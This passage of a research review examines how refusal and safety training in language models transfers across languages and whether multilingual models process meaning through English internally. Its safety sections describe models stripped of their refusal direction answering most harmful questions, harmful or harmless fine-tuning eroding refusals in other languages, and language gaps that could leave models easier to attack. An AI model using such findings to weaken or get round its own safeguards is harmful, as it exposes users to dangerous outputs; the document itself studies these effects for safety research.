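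Hong and colleagues explain the advantage by looking at hidden states. They gave each reward model the same passage in five languages and measured how similar the directions of the five hidden states were. Training in Korean made them much more alike, while training in English left them closest to the original model's. The greater similarity was a sign of damage in this case, because the model had lost distinctions it needed. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the English reward models learned from cleaner text, since only the non-English training data was machine-translated.

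### Refusal training in Llama 2

Refusals carried over much less well in *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started from the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and used safety examples from a public Anthropic dataset. In separate runs, they trained it only in English, only in Kamba (a Kenyan language), or in ten languages at once with machine translations of the same examples.

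They tested the results on harmful requests in all ten languages. The high-resource ones were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian. Their harmful-response rate leaves out irrelevant answers, so it is the share of on-topic answers that were harmful. These are the rates after supervised fine-tuning, with Meta's own chat model for comparison:

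| Training | English | Other high-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| English only | 43% | 71% | 80% |
| Kamba only | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| All ten languages | 52% | 59% | 71% |
| Meta's chat model | 30% | 37% | 57% |

Safety training in English halved the rate in English but lowered it by only 4 points in the other high-resource languages. In French it rose from 70% to 76%. The low-resource average moved by less than a point. Reinforcement learning with an English reward model gave much the same pattern. Training in Kamba did not lower the rate even in Kamba, where it went from 74% to 75%.

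Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, and that a model with too little low-resource text can't learn to refuse in those languages however good the later training is. Their best evidence is that the gap between high- and low-resource languages grew from 3 points before any safety training to 13 points after training on all ten languages equally. A reward model they trained on all ten languages also picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

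They also tested the claim directly with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. After the same safety training in ten languages, ALMA's harmful-response rate in low-resource languages was 68.2%, against 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. But the rate in high-resource languages also fell by 2.4 points, so the gap did not change. If a lack of low-resource text caused the gap, extra pretraining that included such text should have narrowed it.

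Other causes are possible. The Kamba training examples were machine-translated, possibly badly, and a model can't learn refusal from garbled text. The rates are also noisy, because the untrained model gave on-topic answers to only about a quarter of the low-resource requests. The pretraining explanation fits most of these results, but the experiment can't separate it from bad translation.

### Twelve European languages in 2026

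Later work has often changed the training objective to close the gap that Shen and colleagues found, as Lemofouet and colleagues describe. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, returned to the more basic question of whether one training language is enough. They built RefusEU, a dataset in English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. A language model wrote the harmful questions directly in each language instead of translating them from English. Each question has a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. For each language, the training set has 2,889 pairs and the test set has 1,400 questions.

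The starting models were copies of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These copies answered most of the harmful questions. Krasnodębska and colleagues then retrained them with DPO on four mixtures of languages. In this table, "higher" is the average harmful-response rate over the first six languages in the list above, and "lower" is the average over the other six, which the researchers class as low-resource:

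| Training data | Pairs | 8B, higher | 8B, lower | 70B, higher | 70B, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, no retraining | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
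| Meta's original release | n/a | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough, and the results for the 70B model support this. After English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian questions and 13.5% of the Slovak ones. Training in all twelve languages reduced these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. Some of that gain may come from the amount of data, because the twelve-language mixture has twelve times as many pairs as the English one. Dang and colleagues' experiment suggests that language variety helps by itself, but they measured answer quality, and nobody has run the same comparison on RefusEU.

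Krasnodębska and colleagues describe the twelve-language mixture as the safest for both model sizes, but in their own results for the 8B model it has the highest average rate of the four mixtures, at 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English only.

They also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with equal amounts of data. English training gave the lowest average rate of harmful answers across all twelve test languages, followed by French at 3.5%. Latvian training gave an average of 20.8%, and 35% of answers to English questions were still harmful. In seven of the eleven other languages, English training produced a lower rate than training in the language itself. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Uneven data quality doesn't seem to explain the poor results of Latvian training. A reviewer who checked samples found the same share of dangerous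 answers, 63%, among the rejected answers in Latvian and in French, yet French training worked well.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also report that refusals transfer better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. But training in English worked better than training in a related language. The rate in Czech was 5.6% after Polish training and 2.4% after English training.

### What the low rates in the small model hide

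The 8B model's success with English training looks less impressive given the languages it answered in. After the retraining, only 23% of its answers to Slovak questions were in Slovak, down from 74%, and only 41% of its answers to Czech questions were in Czech, down from 82%. Many of the other answers were presumably refusals in English. Such refusals still protect people, and gpt-oss-20b, the safest of the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, almost always refused in English. They are also some evidence that a Slovak request can activate a judgement learned in English.

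The model may also have become worse at everything else in these languages. General knowledge survived almost intact. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covered eleven languages here, the 8B model scored 52.35% before retraining and between 52.04% and 52.36% afterwards. The 70B model scored 72.97% before and at least 72.73% after. Multiple-choice questions don't require the model to write anything, however. Krasnodębska and colleagues also gave the models 50 harmless writing tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the six lower-resource languages the averages were:

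| Training data | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, no retraining | 2.05 | 4.15 |
| English only | 1.14 | 3.48 |
| All twelve | 1.71 | 3.31 |

A score of 1.14 is close to the lowest possible. Because every pair in the training data rewards a refusal, the 8B model may have begun to refuse harmless requests too, or to answer them in the wrong language. The study did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear which happened. Either way, the 3.3% harmful-response rate after English training is partly due to the model no longer giving useful answers. Training in all twelve languages did less damage to the 8B model than training in English, but slightly more to the 70B model.

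### Toxicity, resources or knowledge of the language?

The studies may disagree because reductions in toxicity transfer more easily than refusal. Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both trained Llama 2 7B, so the model's knowledge of each language was the same. Training in English cut toxic text across 17 languages by more than half, but refusal hardly transferred to French. This is plausibly because a model can become less toxic just by turning down a few neurons, whereas to refuse, it must recognise a request as harmful and then do something new.

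RefusEU complicates this account. English-only refusal training lowered the 8B model's harmful-response rate on RefusEU from 59.4% to 2.5%, and on RTP-LX from 18.1% to 1.0%, so both kinds of behaviour carried over. Two differences could explain why refusal transferred here and not in Llama 2. First, Shen and colleagues used other training methods, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning transferred poorly even for toxicity. Second, Meta had already given Llama 3.1 safety training in several languages, and removing the refusal direction may not have erased all of it. The English examples may have restored refusals the model had learned earlier, in which case RefusEU overstates how well English training would teach refusal from scratch.

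The studies divide more clearly by resource level, since the successful transfers all involved languages with plenty of text. The toxicity scorer that Li and colleagues used covers only high- and medium-resource languages, and Dang and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya 23 was built for. RefusEU's low-resource group includes Polish and Czech, so Ivanova's objection to grouping Polish with Yoruba applies to it too. Only Shen and colleagues trained and tested in languages such as Igbo and Kamba, and they found almost no transfer from English. But resource level can't be the whole explanation, because French has abundant text and did no better in their experiment.

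How well the model knows the language explains more. It fits the correlation in mGPT, the failure of Kamba training in Kamba, and the weak results of Latvian training in Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model writes much better Slovenian than the 8B model, yet after English-only training it gave harmful answers to 19.8% of Slovenian questions, compared with 2.1% for the 8B model. The 8B model's low rate may partly reflect its poor Slovenian, since it replied in Slovenian less than half the time and scored 1.08 out of 5 on harmless Slovenian tasks. Knowing a language well helps a model recognise a harmful request, but it also lets the model give a competent harmful answer when it fails to refuse. The danger may be greatest in languages that a model writes well but in which it does not yet refuse reliably.

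### Refusals can also be lost across languages

Poppi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others. Lemofouet and colleagues describe experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) in which fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data in a new or invented language also eroded its refusals. Adapting an open model to an African language may therefore make it more fluent but less safe.

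Poppi and colleagues' result suggests that the languages share at least part of the refusal mechanism. Upadhayay and Behzadan's result makes that inference less secure. If harmless training can also weaken refusals, some of the loss may come from general disruption of the model's weights, which could affect every language even if the model judged harm separately in each one.

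## Do multilingual models work in English internally?

English safety training transfers best to languages that a model already knows well. This may be because the model processes those languages partly in English, in which case English training would affect them too. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found that the middle layers of Llama 2 give more probability to the English version of an answer than to the version in the correct language, even when neither the question nor the correct answer is in English. Later studies have found a similar lean towards English in newer models. It is weaker in models trained on a more even mix of languages, and its measured size depends heavily on the method.

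### How the logit lens works

Wendler and colleagues relied on the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The hidden states after earlier layers have the same length as the final one, so the model's usual scoring step works on them too:

1. Give the model a prompt and record the hidden state h at the last position after some middle layer.
2. Rescale h to a standard length, as the model does before its final prediction.
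3. Score every token and turn the scores into probabilities in the usual way:

P(next token = t | h) = e^(uₜ · h) / Σₛ e^(uₛ · h)

where uₜ is the list of numbers for token t and the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. The result is the prediction that the model would make if all the remaining layers left the hidden state unchanged. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

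### Prompts with a one-word answer

The logit lens produces probabilities for tokens, not for languages, and many tokens belong to several languages. The token "an", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote prompts with only one sensible next word, in a language that they could identify. They used three tasks:

- In the translation task, the prompt lists four words with their translations, followed by a fifth word without one.
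- In the repetition task, the prompt has the same layout, but the model only has to copy the fifth word.
- In the fill-in task, the model reads a description with the key word missing, such as a sentence about something people use to play football, and supplies the word. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in English, and a translation program put them into the other languages.

They focused on Chinese because many Chinese words are a single token in Llama 2's vocabulary, and because Chinese does not put spaces between words. They kept 139 Chinese words whose English translations are also single tokens. The logit lens gives one probability for each Chinese word and one for its English translation, and the two are directly comparable. They repeated the tests with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after dropping any word that began with the same token as its English translation.

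In one example, the prompt gives the French word "fleur" and asks for its Chinese translation. The final layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 correctly ranks "花" first. Decoding the middle layers gives "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

### Three phases in the 70-billion-parameter model

The largest Llama 2 has 80 layers. When it translates into Chinese, its hidden states pass through three phases:

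| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | More probable version of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. It is about 15 bits when all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, and 1 bit when two tokens each have half the probability. In the first half of the model, the probabilities are spread so widely that the logit lens output is little more than noise. Around the middle, the probability suddenly concentrates on a few tokens, with the English word most likely. In the last ten layers, the Chinese word becomes more likely than the English one.

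Token energy measures how much of a hidden state is relevant to predicting the next token. Wendler and colleagues take the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each token's unembedding vector, square the results and average them. They divide this by the average squared similarity between the tokens' own vectors, then take the square root. A value of 100% means the hidden state is as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is, while at 20% most of the hidden state points in directions that barely affect the next word.

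The smaller Llama 2 models went through the same sequence on the translation and fill-in tasks. The repetition task was an exception in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of the English word. In the other languages, the English word's probability still rose first, even though the model only had to copy a word.

### Concepts that lie closer to English

Wendler and colleagues argue that between layers 41 and 70 the model works with concepts rather than English words, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model was trained on so much more English. They reject a 2023 Estonian news article's description of a chatbot as thinking in English and translating into Estonian at the last moment, although the "flower" example seems to fit it. Their evidence is the low token energy. If the middle layers held little more than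 an English word, their hidden states should be much closer to the vocabulary.

The logit lens can return an English word even when a hidden state contains no English, as an invented example shows. Suppose each word and hidden state is described by two numbers. The first measures how strongly it relates to flowers, and the second measures its language, with positive values for Chinese and negative ones for English. "Flower" is (3, −1) and "花" is (2, 2). A hidden state of (2, 0) is about flowers and neutral between the languages. It gives "flower" a score of 6 and "花" a score of 4, so the English word gets 88% of the probability, only because it is more strongly tied to the concept. If later layers move the hidden state to (2, 2), the scores become 4 and 8, and the Chinese word gets 98%.

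Low token energy doesn't show whether a model works in English, because a hidden state could also contain an English word plus a lot of unrelated information. Wendler and colleagues say they understand little about how the concept space is structured. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the effect on the output. Activation patching, for example, replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another run.

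### Whole sentences and steering

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended the analysis from single words to ordinary sentences. They had four open models write 720 sentences each from prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word, GPT-4o judged whether an English equivalent appeared among the tokens that the logit lens decoded from the layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before the French ones, but English equivalents of the small grammatical words did not appear. Across the generated sentences, nouns and verbs often had English equivalents among the decoded tokens, while in Llama 3.1 and Aya 23 prepositions and articles rarely did.

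The share of words with an English stage varied between models. These are the figures for Mandarin, beside the number of languages that Schut and colleagues list for each model's training:

| Model | Training languages | Words with an English stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models that cover more languages show less English, but coverage can't explain all of the variation. Mixtral and Llama 3.1 both cover French and German well and still differ. The method may also overstate the English stage, because it counts a word if a close synonym appears anywhere in the decoded list, which makes chance matches more likely.

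Their second experiment is stronger because it changes what the model writes. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the hidden state to push the output in some direction:

h ← h + γv, with for example v = h(love) − h(hate)

Here γ sets the strength of the push, and in practice each term is an average over several sentences. Schut and colleagues made vectors for 72 topics in five languages, and added a second vector to set the output language. They counted a sentence as a success if it contained the target word and did not collapse into nonsense. English topic vectors worked best overall, even better than vectors made in the output language.

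Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make decisions about meaning in a space centred on English. They argue that this space is not universal, because vectors from every language should work equally well in a universal space. But the result also fits a shared concept space that is biased towards English. The vectors for one topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in similar directions. English vectors may also work better because they are less noisy. The model is most proficient in English, and in Llama 3.1 the English topic words averaged 1.4 tokens, against 1.8 to 2.1 in the other languages. A concurrent study they cite found that English steering was only as good as steering in the target language, or slightly better.

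Another experiment mixed the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent in varying proportions. The models still named the city about as accurately as they did in the two languages separately, and only the language of the answer changed. This suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separate in the hidden state. All four models leaned towards answering in English.

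Schut and colleagues found that the logit lens sometimes decoded obscene words from Llama 3.1 70B while it was writing harmless sentences. The frequency was 18.4% in Dutch and 6.3% in English. Meta's safety tuning for Llama 3.1 covered English, French and German but not Dutch, and they suggest that gaps of this kind could leave a model easier to attack. However, the tuning also left out Mandarin, where the frequency was 7.2%, lower than in French (11.3%) or German (8.1%).

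### Models trained on more Japanese or more languages

If English dominates the middle layers because it dominates the training data, training on a different mix of languages should change the pattern. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* with three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2's training data was 0.10% Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

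On Japanese tasks, Llama 2's middle layers again favoured English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both Japanese and English. In LLM-jp, Japanese dominated the middle layers, and English almost disappeared when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones.

LLM-jp had hardly been trained on Chinese or French. When it answered in Chinese, Japanese words were more probable than English ones in its middle layers, and when it answered in French, English words were more probable. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such a model has two internal languages and relies more on the one closer to the target language. Swallow also used both languages, but always English more. When it translated between French and Chinese, it gave Japanese more probability if the target was French than if it was Chinese, which doesn't fit their conclusion.

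Another experiment measured how Swallow's hidden states change between layer 26, in the middle of the model, and layer 40, the last, averaged over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average change to the hidden state at layer 26 turned the English words into Japanese ones. The change was concentrated in a small number of the hidden state's 5,120 entries. As with the capital of Canada, the model seems able to change the language while mostly keeping the meaning.

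The internal language may also affect the answer. Zhong and colleagues asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year starts. Llama 2's middle layers decoded to "nine", for September, when American schools start, and the correct answer, April, appeared only near the end. In Swallow, "nine" appeared in a single layer, and in LLM-jp it did not appear at all. This is only one question, but it shows how an assumption from one culture could appear partway through a model's processing of another language.

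*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compared Aya 23 8B with Llama 3.1 8B and a Chinese adaptation of Llama 2 on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When Aya translated from English into Chinese, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. Llama 3.1 showed mostly English until the final layers, and the Chinese adaptation showed mostly Chinese almost throughout.

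English was still the strongest language inside Aya, though that example overstates its role because English was the source language and so already in the prompt. Across all 54 tasks, the output language affected the middle layers more than the input language did. Its effect was significant in 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language's effect was significant in 7. Training on many languages therefore seems to add other languages to the middle layers without removing English.

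### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens detects only what affects the next word. It misses information in the remaining directions, such as which language to answer in or what a later layer will need. Token energy is about 20% in Llama 2, so these directions hold most of the hidden state. This matters for safety because a model could represent a request as harmful in a direction that has no effect on the next word at that layer. So decoding an English word from the middle layers during a Swahili request would not show whether the model had recognised the request as harmful.

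Words of more than one token are the next difficulty. Only 13% of the Russian words and 43% of the German words that Wendler and colleagues used were single tokens. For these languages, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", that includes "f", "fl" and "flow", which also begin many other words. Zhong and colleagues instead feed the word to the model token by token and multiply the probabilities. This measures the whole word, but each extra token can only lower the result, so languages whose words split into more tokens are at a disadvantage.

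These measurement problems are worst for low-resource languages. In Llama 2's vocabulary, only one of 99 Estonian test words was a single token. The 7-billion-parameter model took the usual detour through English when translating into Estonian but often got the word wrong, and in the fill-in task it never gave the expected Estonian answer. Wendler and colleagues found that the detour was shorter when a language had its own single tokens, and they suspect that splitting words into fragments pushes the model towards English. If so, the languages with the weakest refusals may depend most on English concepts. But some of the same pattern would appear if the logit lens detected whole English words more easily than Estonian fragments.

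The tasks are also very simple. Supplying the Chinese word for "flower" requires no judgement, and even the sentences that Schut and colleagues studied were short and mostly about everyday topics. None of these experiments used a harmful request in a low-resource language, the case that matters most for safety training.

### Different probes of the same models

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, checked how much of the English stage comes from the logit lens itself. They tested up to 12 models and 27 languages. When translating between two non-English languages, Llama 2 gave English words a high probability in many layers. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three.

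They then compared the logit lens with two other methods on exam questions in many languages. The tuned lens adds a small trained step at each layer, which converts the hidden state into the form that the final layer would produce. The other method represents each language's hidden states at each layer as a cloud of points, without using words, and finds which cloud a new hidden state most resembles. The logit lens showed much more English than either method, both of which favoured the language of the question. In Llama 3.1, the logit lens still found a strong English component at layers where the cloud method already indicated the question's language.

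The English stage may still be real. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final, non-English prediction, which would hide any English stage along the way. The clouds reflect a different property, since a hidden state can carry clear traces of the French text the model has just read and still lie closest to an English word. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method gives a partial view and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

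### Qwen and the models of 2026

The best-known exception to the English stage is Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which was trained on large amounts of both English and Chinese. *Getting More from Less* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the logit lens found no English in its middle layers. The paper gives this result in one sentence, with no figure or numbers, and does not say what the layers decoded to instead. The researchers studied Mistral 7B because it did show an English stage. After they trained it to translate questions from Swahili and Hindi into English, that stage grew larger. Its performance in other languages also improved, with average accuracy at classifying reviews rising from 76.9% to 84.6% when it answered in the language of the review.

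It is unclear whether newer versions of Qwen share the exception. According to *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and two small Gemma models favoured English answers in their middle layers, while larger models tended to favour answers in the language of the question. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 shifts to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese. But that test measured the first word of the model's written reasoning, and *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that Qwen 3 models usually write their reasoning in English, so an English word may simply be the correct prediction there.

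The most detailed test on current models is in *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026). They tested Gemma 3 4B, then repeated the work on Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using activation patching and the logit lens, they found the same order of events in all three. In Gemma, which has 34 layers, a general push towards English takes effect at layers 15 and 16, the content of the particular sentence at layer 17, and a specific language other than English only at layer 24.

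The push towards English was the same whichever sentence the patched hidden state came from. Part of it must reflect the prompts that supplied those hidden states, since they asked for English output. But it took effect about eight layers earlier than the choice of any other language, as a default would. If this order is right, these models lean towards English before the hidden state at the last position can supply the content of the answer, rather than working out an answer in English and then translating it.

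## Is the shared internal space English, or only closest to English?

Multilingual models can develop a shared concept space without any English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small model only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its middle layers showed the same pattern of sharing as those of models trained mostly on English. English still has an advantage in most models because it dominates their training data. How far the sharing extends to languages with little text is much less certain.

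### Three accounts and what they predict

The logit lens finds English words in the middle layers, but it can't show whether the model needs them. Three accounts fit the observation:

- Translation into English: the model turns every input into English words, works on those and translates the result.
- A language-neutral space: the middle layers represent concepts and record the language separately. The concepts lie closest to English words because most of the training text was English.
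- Separate spaces: each language has, at least in part, its own version of every concept, and the model learns to map one version onto another.

Researchers can test these accounts by changing a model's hidden states or its training data:

| Account | Averaging a concept over several languages | Using a vector from one language in another | Training without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | the concept survives | works, best with English vectors | no shared space, or one built on another language |
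| Language-neutral space | the concept survives | works with vectors from any language | a shared space still forms |
| Separate spaces | the concept blurs | works poorly | no shared space |

Averaging representations across languages can provide evidence against separate spaces, but it can't show whether a shared space is English. If the model represented a word from each of five languages as the same English word, the average would still be that English word.

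### Swapping a lemon for a book

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out whether Llama 2 7B stores a concept separately from its language. They gave the model pairs of translation prompts, each with five worked examples and a final word to translate. One prompt might ask for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the end of the book prompt, after a given layer, into the same place in the lemon prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. They repeated this at each of the model's 32 layers for 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

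| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

A state copied from layer 12 changed the language of the answer but not the word, because it already contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study by Fierro and colleagues that found the reverse for factual questions.

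Two hypotheses would explain these results. In the first, the model represents concept and language independently, so the hidden state for "book" in a given language is roughly the sum of a concept part and a language part. In the second, the two are entangled, so the model must convert something like "German-book" into "Italian-book". With ten languages, the first hypothesis requires ten ways of turning a concept into a word, and the second requires 90 conversions, one for each ordered pair of languages.

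To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over k languages. If concept and language are independent, the average is

(1/k) Σᵢ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/k) Σᵢ lᵢ

so the concept comes through intact and only the language part blurs. If they are entangled, the average mixes incompatible versions of the concept, and the translation should get worse.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the result at the position of the French word for "lemon". When they inserted it from layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", with higher probability than when the state came from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages. They compare averaging across languages to a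 majority vote.

Averaging also helped in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya 23 8B and Qwen1.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues reported no English in the middle layers of Qwen1.5. If both results are right, a model can share concepts between languages without any visible English stage.

Dumas and colleagues also inserted averaged states into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. Llama 2 7B wrote definitions at least comparable to those it wrote when given the word itself, so it could use the averaged concept for more than picking one word from a list.

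The main translation test is flawed because Chinese was both one of the five averaged languages and the language of the answer, so the Chinese word for "book" was already in the average. The test also used simple, picturable concepts. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no counterpart in many languages. Fraud and cruelty are not picturable either, and cultures differ on what counts as either one.

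### Shared features

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea of a shared space beyond language. In their semantic hub hypothesis, they propose that a model represents the same meaning in one common space across languages and other kinds of input. According to Dumas and colleagues, Wu's team used the logit lens and found that the middle layers decoded to English whatever the language or type of input. This result is equally consistent with translation into English and with a neutral hub that lies near English.

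A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one does several unrelated jobs, so some researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B and a model from Cohere's Aya family, and found features for grammatical concepts that respond in many unrelated languages. They suggest that the models' internal common language may consist of concepts rather than English words.

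Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a tool that replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, few of them active at a time. They drew a graph of which features activated which others, and tested it by changing features in the original model. For example, the model answers "Austin" when completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

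Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active when researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages. These features activated a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

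This is good evidence that a commercial model shares features across languages, but it concerns one easy question. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Finding the same features in several languages also doesn't show whether the model would have developed them without English.

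### Models trained on 90%, 20% and no English

To answer this, Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models so that they could control the mix of languages. They trained four models, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% down to 20%, and the other languages split the rest equally. They trained a fifth model of the same type without English, using equal amounts of the other four languages. All the models used vocabularies built from equal amounts of text in the training languages, so differences between the models should come from the training mix. They also trained four smaller models, with 4 layers, on children's stories translated into all five languages, and analysed Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

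They then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and scored every feature by how evenly it was active across languages. If A is the number of text samples in a language on which the feature is active, that language's share is

p = A / (sum of A over all languages)

and the feature's score is the entropy of the shares, −Σ p log p, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that is active only on Arabic text scores 0. One that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active equally often in two of them and never in the others scores about 0.43.

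In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the end. The models therefore started with language-specific features, moved to shared ones and partly returned to language-specific ones to write the answer. The curve had this shape at every share of English, including in the model with no English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern.

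This result rules out translation into English as a general explanation of the shared space, since a model that has never been trained on English can't translate into it. Harrasse and colleagues go too far in concluding that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture, because their 4-layer models have the same basic architecture but had similar scores in every layer. Depth evidently matters, and the training text may matter too, since people write about many of the same things in all four languages. The conclusion about the model without English also rests on a score that counts where features are active, not what they do. A feature that responds to numerals or full stops could score highly without representing shared meaning.

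Their analysis of individual sentences is more informative about meaning. They built graphs like Anthropic's for sentences such as "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", and found dense groups of multilingual features in the middle layers and mostly language-specific features in the early and late layers. In the model trained on 90% English, the group of English features in the late layers was sometimes missing, so even that model did not always go through English to reach an answer.

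### English as the default output

English still affected the shared space. As its share of the training data rose, the overlap between its features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84%, though the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a point of convergence. So the shared space forms without English, but the other languages move closer to English when it dominates the training data.

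Harrasse and colleagues also found an advantage for English at the output. In the last layers, each language has a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of its text, and these largely determine which language the model writes in. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, the correct word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but getting the model to produce that exact word usually took further adjustments. Dominant languages had fewer of these features. Citing Lindsey and colleagues, they take this as a sign that English is the default output language and that the model needs an extra push to write in any other. This is consistent with the early push towards English that Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma, Qwen and Llama.

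This experiment did not include a model trained on 90% Arabic, which would have shown whether the default is whichever language dominates the training data. The closest evidence comes from LLM-jp, in which Japanese dominated the middle layers after training on equal amounts of Japanese and English.

The models did better in English than in other languages even when trained on equal amounts of text in all five. Harrasse and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how words enter the shared space. Arabic words were often split into small fragments, so the layers up to layer 3 had to reassemble them before they could represent much meaning. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone, its features changed most in the last layers. A language can therefore have access to the shared space even if the model is poor at converting its words into and out of that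 space.

The models in this study are tiny compared with commercial ones. The experiment shows that languages can share an internal space without English, but none of the five languages is low-resource, so the results don't show that languages with little text share the space equally.

### When the shared space forms

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the averaging test at 26 points during the pretraining of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model for European languages. English made up half of its data for the first 90% of training. French and Spanish had about 6%, Russian and Polish between 2% and 3%, and Finnish and Estonian about 1%.

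Körner and colleagues corrected the flaw in the earlier test by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. They also checked whole words, because a first token can't distinguish "organ" from "organizer". From early in training, translation from an averaged concept was at least as accurate as ordinary translation for most language pairs. The model did not clearly begin with a separate space for each language.

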